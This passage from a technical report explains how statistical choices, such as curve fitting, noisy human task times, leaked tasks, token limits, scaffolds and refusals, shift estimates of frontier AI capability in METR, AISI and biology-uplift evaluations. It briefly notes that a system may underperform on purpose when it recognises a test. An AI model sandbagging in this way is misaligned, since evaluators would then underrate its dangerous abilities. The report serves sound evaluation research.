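where p is the probability that the system succeeds at a task of length t. This is a logistic function of the logarithm of t. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast success declines as tasks get longer. Doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 2^β, which is about 1.5 for a slope of 0.6.

METR estimates h and β separately for each system by maximum likelihood. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones.

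METR computes the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. In each repetition, it draws task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, before recomputing the weights and fitting a new curve. Every repetition uses the same type of curve and the same human times. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a horizon of 320 minutes with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

METR also reports an 80% horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds four times out of five. Setting p to 0.8 gives

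80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, or 719 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 719 × 0.099, or about 71 minutes. In the table, the 50% horizon stays at 719 minutes and only the slope changes.

| Slope | Predicted success, one-minute task | Predicted success, 30-hour task | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.4% | 39% | 45 minutes |
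| 0.6 | 98.1% | 37% | 71 minutes |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 32% | 127 minutes |
| 1.0 | 99.9% | 29% | 180 minutes |

Doubling the slope from 0.5 to 1 quadruples the 80% horizon but changes the predicted success rate on one-minute tasks by less than four percentage points.

Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper, warned in METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) that the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. If a system gets better at tasks it rarely completes, the curve may flatten and the system's 80% horizon may fall. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve but says the suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

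The 80% figure also has two possible meanings, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It could describe a task of average difficulty for its length or a random task of that length. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50%, but at 80% the unusually hard tasks make the horizon for a random task shorter. Suppose the 50% horizon is 719 minutes and the slope for tasks of average difficulty is 1. The 80% horizon is then three hours for those tasks, but under two hours for a random task if the logarithm of difficulty has a standard deviation of 1.5 among tasks of equal length. METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so its 80% horizon is closer to the second definition.

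### Why failing easy tasks can lengthen the horizon

In March 2026, METR published a reanalysis by Alexander Barry, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, after a mistake was found in its code. The code had subtracted a penalty proportional to β² from the log-likelihood. This penalty, a form of regularization, pulled β towards zero and made every curve flatter than the data warranted. When METR made the penalty negligible, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%.

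Flattening the curve raises the estimated horizon of a strong system and lowers that of a weak one. Suppose the data show clearly that a strong system succeeds at 75% of two-hour tasks, but there are few longer tasks to show where its success rate falls to 50%. A curve with a slope of 0.84 through that point reaches 50% at 7.4 hours, and one with a slope of 0.6 reaches it at 12.5 hours. If a weak system succeeds at only 25% of two-hour tasks, the same flattening lowers its horizon from 32 to 19 minutes. The penalty therefore made progress from weak to strong systems look somewhat larger than it was.

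The bootstrap gave no warning of the mistake, because the computer applied the same penalty in every repetition.

AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and these failures also flatten the fitted curve. Maximum likelihood heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, about ten times as much as a failure on a task with a predicted rate of 50%. The best fit is therefore a flatter curve, which predicts a lower success rate on easy tasks and, for a strong system, a higher one on very long tasks.

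In a demonstration, Barry changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were strictly better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Opus 4.6 was the only system in the analysis whose 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because that horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

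Grading errors can distort the horizon in the same way. One of Barry's alternative curves multiplies the logistic probability by 0.995, to allow for a one-in-200 chance of failing even a trivial task. A grader with a sensitivity of 0.995 and perfect specificity gives the same formula. So test code that wrongly fails a few easy runs lowers a plain success rate but can raise a strong system's 50% time horizon.

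### Other curves for the same results

Barry fitted eleven alternatives to METR's curve. One kept the logistic form but gave all systems the same slope. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, or minimised squared errors so that a single surprising failure mattered less. Four followed the observed success rates without assuming a formula, for example by taking a rolling average over tasks of similar length.

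For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. They generally lowered the 50% horizon and often raised the 80% horizon. Estimates for most other systems changed less.

Barry tested how well each curve predicted new data by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and predicting the missing family. The logistic curve with a shared slope had the lowest error on both measures. Estimating a separate slope for each system, as METR's standard method does, seems to add more noise than information. Barry's figures imply that the shared slope gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30% below its published value, and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 36 minutes, roughly a third above its published value.

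Several of the other curves predicted nearly as well as METR's, so the test does not identify a single horizon. It also provides little evidence about tasks longer than the longest in the suite. Two curves can make similar predictions for the tasks in the suite and still reach a 50% success rate at different task lengths.

The alternatives so far all distinguish tasks only by human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) examined this assumption for 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They define a system's success curve as its average success rate over tasks of each length, and its time horizon as the length at which this average falls to 50%. Their first statistical model keeps the shared slope but replaces the logarithm of human time with a flexible function that can rise faster at some lengths than at others. Their second is an item-response model, a type used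 to score school exams. It estimates a difficulty for every task, so two tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty.

The function was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range were hardly more difficult for AI systems. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

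Both models predicted held-out task families better on average than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. For most individual systems, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimates changed most for six systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the curves nearly coincided. The flat region therefore affects estimates of past AI progress more than the estimates relevant to current release decisions.

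Nguyen and Fithian also found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task, the attempts either all passed or all failed. If the logistic curve were right and attempts were independent, only about 60% of the sets would be like this. METR describes a similar pattern for GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third. The bootstrap accounts for this similarity between attempts at the same task because it resamples whole tasks as well as attempts.

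### Public and private tasks

An evaluator also has to decide which tasks to include when fitting the curve. The instructions and solutions for 34 of METR's 228 tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a system on them, deliberately or by accident. Barry refitted the curves without these tasks. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

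Most of this fall came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people at least eight hours. All five RE-Bench tasks in the suite are public. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of them and from 25% to 100% on another. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench material. Opus 4.6 also did well on other tasks that involve optimising a program, so Barry suspects that the gains are real.

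The kind of error the 40% represents depends on why Opus 4.6 did well. If it is simply good at this kind of work, the change is sampling error, which the bootstrap covers, and shows how much a few tasks can influence the estimate. If it had seen the solutions, the published figure would be biased upwards, and adding more tasks with leaked solutions would not remove the bias. The success rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

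Removing the 34 tasks may not remove every leaked answer. In *Against the METR graph* (2026), Witkin checked the contamination warnings for 35 task families in METR's earlier suite. Eleven families consisted of tasks with public solutions, and ten more consisted of tasks that were themselves public. These counts are of families in an older suite, so they don't directly give the number of tasks affected today.

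### Noise in the human times

METR's bootstrap treats every human time as exact, but people differ a lot in how long they take. Barry measured this variation using tasks with several successful human attempts. About 80% of individual times were within a factor of three of the task's true length, defined as the typical time over many attempts. Where METR had only an expert's estimate, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

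The longest tasks have the weakest data. According to METR, the suite contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. The other 26 depend on estimates.

Random errors in the human times bias the horizon estimates rather than cancelling out. METR is more likely to have overestimated the lengths of the tasks with the longest recorded times. If a system completes a task labelled 16 hours that really takes 6, the success counts as evidence about 16-hour tasks when METR fits its curve. This can raise a system's 50% horizon when it is close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. Mislabelled lengths also mix easy and hard tasks, which flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon.

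As a simple check, Barry capped every recorded time at eight hours, and the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by 10% to 15%. Capping the times would lower the horizons somewhat even if the original times were right, so the check gives only a rough idea of the problem.

The second method, simulation and extrapolation (SIMEX), adds more noise to see what noise does. The computer multiplies the human times by random factors, using smaller factors for tasks with more human attempts, and refits the curve. It does this 200 times for each level of added noise, λ, where λ = 1 means adding as much noise as the data are thought to contain already. The horizon tends to follow

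horizon with added noise = published horizon × exp(bλ),

and the fitted value of b shows how fast it grows. Noise-free data correspond to λ = −1, so SIMEX multiplies the published horizon by exp(−b). For Opus 4.6 this factor is 0.64, and the horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes.

The table shows the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 for four curves. The first column of results is calculated from Barry's corrected figures and percentage changes, except for the published value.

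| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, after SIMEX | Private tasks, after SIMEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's method) | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull survival curve | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

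After the correction, the four curves nearly agree. This suggests that noise in the human times may explain much of their earlier disagreement, though all four corrections rely on the same assumptions about the noise.

SIMEX is limited because it can add noise to the data but can't remove it, so it has to extend a trend beyond the data. That trend is also uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon of Opus 4.6 sometimes stayed the same and sometimes rose by 150%, which would imply cutting the original estimate by 60%. Barry says the noise could account for 25% to 40% of the Opus 4.6 horizon under METR's curve, but that anything from zero to 60% is possible for the leading systems. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise had little effect on 50% horizons.

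SIMEX also assumes that the human times are right on average. If every time were double its true value, every horizon would be too, and the simulations would not reveal the error.

### Whether a wide interval covers these errors

Barry concludes that reasonable changes to the analysis generally leave the estimates inside METR's published intervals, and that the choice of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty. METR's change of task suite supports the second point. The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, below the original interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes, even though most of the tasks were the same.

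Critics point out that the first suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the leading systems of 2025 fell, so one or two extra successes could noticeably change a result. Kwa agrees that the lack of long tasks was becoming a problem, and says Opus 4.5's true horizon could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

The bootstrap interval reflects this shortage, at least for the kinds of task in the suite, but it may not reflect the other errors. An alternative estimate can lie inside an interval only because the interval is wide for an unrelated reason.

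The published interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.66 on a logarithmic scale. If the SIMEX correction is right, the published horizon is biased upward by 0.45 on that scale, or 0.7 standard errors. By the coverage formula for a biased estimate, the interval would then contain the true horizon about 90% of the time, close to the nominal 95%. If METR had four times as many tasks with the same noise in their human times, the standard error would halve and coverage would fall to about 73%. With 16 times as many tasks, coverage would be about 23%, and the corrected estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes would probably fall outside the interval, even though the error in the human times would be no larger.

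Adding longer tasks with accurate human times would reduce both the bias and the standard error, because the leading system's estimated capability would no longer be near the limit of the task lengths in the suite.

Testing one change at a time can also understate the combined effect. The 99.5% ceiling, the private tasks and the SIMEX correction together reduce the Opus 4.6 horizon to 5 hours 9 minutes, close to the bottom of the interval. That figure has its own sampling error, so a 95% interval around it would extend well below 5 hours. (Running every combination of reasonable choices is called multiverse analysis.)

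A bigger objection concerns the quality of the human times. Witkin points out that METR recruited its contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks and had about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, with speed bonuses that only the fastest could win. On a few issues from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained it were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. If maintainers were five times faster across the whole suite, the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about 2.4 hours of an experienced maintainer's work, far outside the published interval.

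Part of this dispute is about which quantity to estimate. METR says its times describe someone with little prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, and acknowledges that they probably overestimate how long an expert would need. Horizons of 12 hours for a newcomer and 2.4 hours for a maintainer could both be correct. The maintainer's time is probably more relevant to a threshold on automating AI research, since developers would be replacing researchers who know their own code.

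Other conventions have smaller effects. Kwa estimates that using the arithmetic rather than the geometric mean would lengthen the average human time by about 25%. Counting the time contractors spent on failed attempts would also lengthen it.

Witkin goes too far in concluding that the METR graph can't be saved. If the human times were wrong by the same factor for every task, the ratio between two systems' horizons would not change. Barry has also measured the random part of the error that Witkin said nobody could put an interval around. But Witkin plausibly argues that the factor would vary, because expertise may save much more time on long tasks than on short ones. In that case, horizons would have grown more slowly than METR estimated.

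The time a task takes humans may also be a poor guide to difficulty outside METR's tasks. Kwa notes that on SWE-Lancer, a freelance job's price did not predict whether AI systems could do it, though price should roughly track an engineer's hours. On METR's own suite, human time and difficulty are strongly connected overall. Even there, Nguyen and Fithian found that after rescaling, the published horizons match their model's unitless ability scores almost perfectly, and more closely than the model's own time horizons do. METR's curve may therefore rank systems well but give the wrong number of minutes.

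Most of these corrections lower the 50% horizon, so a developer who bases safeguards on the published figure would usually err on the side of caution. But METR's method probably underestimates the 80% horizon by up to half, so a model could be closer to a threshold that depends on reliable performance than the published figure indicates.

### Outcome models in a biology trial

Evaluators in biology sometimes measure what people can do with an AI system's help, and the choice of statistical model can change whether that help appears to make a difference. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight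 weeks, participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

The researchers preregistered completion of all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio, the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them, was 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

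The trial was too small for this result to show that the systems did not help. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also fitted a Bayesian model they had not specified in advance. It combines the results of all five tasks, allows for differences in participants' skill, and pulls the estimated effect on each task towards the average effect. The model gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. A 95% credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and its prior assumptions are right. The upper end here matches that of the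 first interval by coincidence. The model gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all.

| Outcome and analysis | Ratio, AI to no AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks, direct comparison | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| All three core tasks, Bayesian model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| A typical task, Bayesian model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Cell culture, direct comparison | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
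| Cell culture, participants who attended at least 90% of sessions or finished early | 1.28 | 1.02 to 1.63 |

The first two rows describe the same outcome for the same people, but one ratio is below 1 and the other is above 1. The Bayesian model moved the estimate because the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Using those tasks to adjust the estimate is reasonable if AI helps to a similar degree with different laboratory tasks, but less reasonable if it helps with following a procedure and not with designing one. The trial offers some evidence that AI's help is uneven in this way. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the language models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, the one task where the AI group had the lower success rate.

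The 1.42 figure also refers to a hypothetical new task, drawn from a population represented in the model by only five examples. Hong and colleagues tried four versions of the model and found similar pooled effects, though the results for individual tasks differed. Cross-validation clearly favoured the two versions that allowed for participants' skill but barely distinguished between them. These comparisons do not test whether the five tasks represent the work a real attacker would have to do.

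Only the interval in the last row excludes 1. That analysis leaves out 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, so it no longer compares two complete randomised groups. If AI affected who kept attending, the comparison would be biased.

A third approach counts partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps and modelled how far each participant got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 steps, and the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. This uses much more information than counting finishers, but it assumes that AI multiplies the odds of passing every step of a task by the same factor. In molecular cloning, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last. If the question is whether a novice could finish, a model that averages over the earlier steps may overestimate how much AI helps.

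These results would lead to different decisions under different thresholds. For example, a policy might require stronger safeguards if AI at least doubles a novice's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. Fitting a normal curve to the logarithm of the Bayesian result gives a probability of about 13% that AI has this effect. The direct comparison gives no such probability, but its interval also includes a doubling. A developer who reported only that the primary outcome showed no significant difference would omit that possibility.

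A trial large enough to settle the matter would be very expensive. If AI raises the completion rate for the core tasks by a factor of 1.42, from 6.6% to 9.3%, a trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting the increase with the same one-sided test. A longer trial or one with easier tasks would need fewer people, but it would also measure something different.

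## The gap between what a system did in the test and what it could do

An estimate can also be too low because of runs that nobody tried. Suppose an AI model runs out of tokens halfway through an attack. The grader correctly fails the run, and the statistical model correctly counts it as a failure. But an attacker could give the same AI model ten times as many tokens, and it might then succeed.

### The best success rate within an actor's means

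Capability thresholds usually concern what someone could do with a system, so the estimand has to say who that someone is. Let E be the set of all elicitations that a given actor could afford and put together, including prompts, tools, token budgets and extra training. If θ(e) is the system's true success rate on this type of task with elicitation e, the estimand is

θ_max = the largest θ(e) for any e in E.

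A criminal group with an ordinary paid account has fewer options than a state that has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The same model can therefore have a different θ_max for each.

A test covers only one or a few set-ups. If the actor could also have used a tested set-up, that set-up's true success rate can't be higher than θ_max. So if the scoring is accurate, weak elicitation can only push the estimate down, though sampling error can still push it either way.

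Grader errors and cheating aside, the model in the running example passed 60 of 200 tasks, and the interval was 24% to 36%. If a better scaffold would raise the true success rate to 42%, only about 4% of intervals from repeated tests with the weaker scaffold would contain 42%. The bootstrap can't reveal this 12-point gap because it resamples the same 200 runs, all of which used the weaker scaffold.

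Kirgis and colleagues point out that whether a tight token limit counts as an error depends on the claim. If the developer claims only that this model passes 30% of tasks with this scaffold and budget, the limit is a problem only if someone applies the figure to an actor with more money. If the claim is about the model's general ability to attack networks, the measurement is wrong.

### When choosing a set-up makes the score too high

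The main exception is when an evaluator tries several set-ups on the same tasks and reports the best score. Suppose five scaffolds all have a true success rate of 30%, and each score has a standard error of 3.2 points. The largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard errors above the mean, so the best score will average about 33.8%. With 20 equally good scaffolds, it would average about 36%.

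When five scaffolds attempt the same tasks, their results are correlated, because an easy selection of tasks helps all of them. If the correlation is ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.74 between attempts at the same programming problem, which would reduce the excess to about 1.9 points.

Using separate tasks for development and testing removes this bias. The developer could try all five scaffolds on 50 tasks, pick the winner and run only that one on the other 150. The winner's luck on the first 50 tasks doesn't carry over, so the second score is an unbiased estimate of that scaffold's true performance, which is at most θ_max. Near-copies of a task have to go in the same group. If the developer adjusts the scaffold after seeing the test results, the test tasks become development tasks.

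The split raises the standard error from 3.2 to 3.7 points with 150 test tasks. It also makes the choice of scaffold less reliable, because each score on 50 tasks has a standard error of 6.5 points, and a scaffold that is truly five points better could easily score lower.

Picking the best result separately for each task has a much larger effect. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR constructed a hypothetical "composite" agent that did as well on every task as the best real agent. The composite's time horizon was about 10 hours, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max alone. METR built it to show that its tasks could be used to measure longer horizons than any agent had reached, and warned that the figure was "significantly biased upward" because the method selects lucky results. If five set-ups each had an independent 30% chance of success on every task, a composite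 of the five would succeed on 83% of the tasks on average.

For some actors, 83% would be the right figure. An attacker who tries five times to get into a network, for example, will notice when one attempt succeeds. But a novice with five protocols for growing a virus can't tell which one works, so having five helps much less.

The same difference affects tests that let a model keep submitting answers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 999 submissions per run and counted the run as a success if any was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission added 25.2 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Even the second figure may overstate the practical gain, because a model can give the right answer and then replace it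 with a wrong one. When the researchers scored only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. An evaluator who supplies feedback that the actor wouldn't have is testing a set-up outside the actor's means, so the score can exceed θ_max.

### Token budgets

Much of the recent evidence on weak elicitation concerns token limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports joint work with the security company Irregular, published in March 2026. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt, with a tool that condensed earlier work so that the model could continue past the limit of its working memory. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of points:

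success rate at T tokens ≈ s₀ + b × log₂(T/T₀),

where s₀ is the success rate at a starting budget of T₀ and b is the gain per doubling. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

If the hypothetical developer's limit was 2.5 million tokens and each doubling adds 3 points, the model would reach the 40% threshold at about 25 million tokens. An attacker could easily afford that, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and all cost less than $60.

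A low token limit can hide an ability altogether. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. With a limit of 100 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps and was still improving at the limit. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could complete the attack with a limit below 30 million tokens. A test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completions in ten attempts, and the Wilson interval, 0% to 28%, would have narrowly excluded the 30% that Mythos Preview achieved with 100 million.

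AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts. This doesn't measure an elicitation gap, because the model had changed. The rise from three to six could also be luck, since there is more than a one-in-three chance that two equally good versions would differ by at least that much. AISI had other grounds for calling the later version stronger, including that it completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, when the first version had not completed it at all.

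Token limits also distort time horizons, since longer tasks need more tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed rose almost in proportion to the time a person would take, with an hour-long task needing millions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the 80% horizon for the leading models on cyber tasks rose from about 2 hours to 14. The higher figure depends partly on extrapolation, because the longest task in that suite takes 12 hours. AISI still uses the lower limit for its trend estimates, partly to keep them comparable over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do.

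Outside cybersecurity, the results are mixed. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from 2025 and 2026 on five benchmarks and compared scores at commonly used budgets with scores at larger ones.

| Benchmark | Common budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
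| TerminalBench, command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The small gains in software don't mean tokens are unimportant there, since the common budgets were already large. On HealthBench, by contrast, the score hardly moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. If so, they may help less with written answers to biology questions than with cyber attacks, but none of the seven benchmarks in these studies tested dangerous biology.

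### Missing tools, unfamiliar scaffolds and refusals

Agents also fail because the test environment hinders them. Kirgis and colleagues collected reports in which tool-use errors accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10%. They also cite evidence that a developer's training can make a model do worse in scaffolds built by others, presumably because it was trained with different tools and instructions.

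The choice of scaffold can shift a model's score by more than the sampling error of a typical evaluation. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran the same models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. Switching scaffolds changed a model's score by up to 0.267, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and also changed the ranking of the models.

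Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark asks agents to collect records from an unreliable database. The standard scaffold handled retries, duplicates and submission by itself, and seven models submitted identical data. When the models had to take these steps themselves and were scored against the true records, the results ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two open models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score can't be interpreted without a description of the scaffold. But a safety estimate can legitimately include a scaffold that does much of the task if an attacker could build or download it, because the attacker only needs the combined system to work.

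Refusals cause a different kind of shortfall. A model that declines to help with an attack gets the same failing score as a model that can't do it. Suppose 16 of the 140 failures in the running example were refusals. The success rate without refusals would then be between 30% and 38%, but the developer can't determine the exact rate from these results.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, showed that models with similar knowledge can refuse dangerous requests at very different rates. They tested four models from 2024 on about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, which the models almost never refused, and on 39 dangerous requests based on those questions. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70% to 75% of the multiple-choice questions right, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1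 with 10% to 15%. An evaluation that used only the dangerous requests and scored refusals as failures would have made o1 look much less knowledgeable than GPT-4o.

Whether to count refusals as failures also depends on the actor. Refusals hinder someone who has only the public version and can't get around its safeguards, but they don't matter if the actor has stolen the weights and trained the refusals away. Bowen and colleagues recommend testing the system both with its safeguards and without them. For the second test, a developer may have to train a "helpful-only" version that does whatever the user asks.

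A system may also underperform on purpose when it recognises a test, which can make its scores too low in every set-up the evaluator tries.

### Estimating what the test missed

The most direct way to check whether a system could have done better than it did in the test is a budget curve, which plots the success rate against the number of tokens. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound on what more tokens would achieve. Extrapolating the curve would avoid the expense of long runs, but AISI still lists forecasting high-budget results from low-budget runs as an open problem.

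The running example shows why this is hard. Suppose the developer raises the limit from 2.5 million to 10 million tokens and the model solves 12 more of the 200 tasks, for a score of 36%. If the gain per doubling stays the same, the score at 50 million tokens will be about 43%. The 95% interval for that prediction is 34% to 52%, and it assumes the curve stays logarithmic. The results so far also fit a curve that levels off just after 10 million tokens, which would keep the score at 36%, below the threshold.

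Extrapolation can also miss an ability that appears only at larger token budgets. On The Last Ones, an evaluator who recorded completions at budgets up to 10 million tokens would see none, and a line fitted to those results would predict none at any budget. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning, but the evaluator then has to assume how progress through the first steps relates to the chance of finishing.

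A flat curve is better evidence, though it has limits too. McFadyen and colleagues measure the growth that remains when the budget runs out as

g = [ s(T_max) − s(T_max/2) ] / log₁₀ 2,

where s is the success rate and T_max the largest budget tested. This gives the gain in points for each tenfold increase in tokens, and they call growth weak if g is below 1. All ten models tested on AISI's narrow cyber tasks were above that level at 50 million tokens. The rule is sensitive to luck, however. With 71 cyber tasks and five attempts at each, one extra success during the last doubling is enough to bring g to about 1.

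McFadyen and colleagues also warn that a plateau may come from a time limit, a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of earlier work. A flat curve therefore suggests that more tokens won't help in the same scaffold, but it doesn't show whether a better scaffold would.

Another comparison is between a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3, an open model family, to make helpful-only versions. These refused far less often and kept their accuracy on the chemistry questions, so the training removed refusals without revealing or adding knowledge. We can infer little from this about a model trained specifically for cyber attacks. If such training raised the invented model's score from 30% to 34% on fresh tasks, the developer would know that the gap was at least about 4 points, give or take sampling error.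 A small gain would not set an upper limit on the gap, because poor training data also produce small gains. A large gain might come from teaching the model something new, but it would still count toward this estimand if the actor could do the same training.

Evaluators can also retest older systems with newer elicitation methods. The difference between the old and new scores measures the elicitation gap, except for any capability the newer method also fails to elicit. A developer with ten such gaps from earlier models could use them to judge how much a new evaluation might have missed.

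The gaps seem to be growing. Of the models McFadyen and colleagues tested on FrontierMath, the oldest, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later ones generally kept improving as the budget increased. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens on cyber tasks. Past gaps therefore probably understate the gap for the next model.

### METR's checks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

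METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 combined several of these methods within about two weeks. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, more than it had ever used, partly because this scaffold consumed more tokens per action. Raising the budget beyond 5 million tokens improved the time horizon only modestly. This differs from AISI's results on cyber tasks, perhaps because METR's tasks needed fewer tokens at the lengths this model could manage.

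METR also tried two other scaffolds. In OpenAI's own Codex software, where the model might have been expected to do best, its horizon was less than an hour. The model also seemed to do worse in a simple scaffold that automatically condenses earlier work than in METR's usual one. The comparison is rough because METR couldn't run the scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. METR separately tested the model on two long programming projects that would each take a skilled person more than 20 hours. Across two versions of the model, all five attempts at each project failed, although one attempt made notably more progress than GPT-5 had.

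Each check tests a specific explanation for a low score. The token curve makes it unlikely that more tokens alone would have changed the result much, and the other scaffolds rule out two possible improvements. But testing another set-up can only raise the lower bound on the system's capability or leave it unchanged. It can't provide an upper bound on what the system could do with set-ups that METR did not try.

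For those, METR relied on assurances from OpenAI. The company stated that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. They are valuable because OpenAI knew far more about the model than an outside tester could learn in two weeks, but they can't cover techniques that nobody at OpenAI had discovered. METR's confidence interval would also have been the same if one of the assurances had been false.

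METR then allowed for further progress by projecting OpenAI's trend forward. It started the projection 60 days before the evaluation, in case OpenAI had already been using a similar model internally, and took the 97.5th percentile of the simulated results. This gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR considered too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing. The projection accounts for sampling error and the speed of progress, but does not separately account for weak elicitation. A sevenfold gap, like the one AISI found between token budgets in cyber tasks, would by itself raise an estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes to about 19 hours. METR's token curve is a good reason to think that more tokens would not have produced such a gap here.

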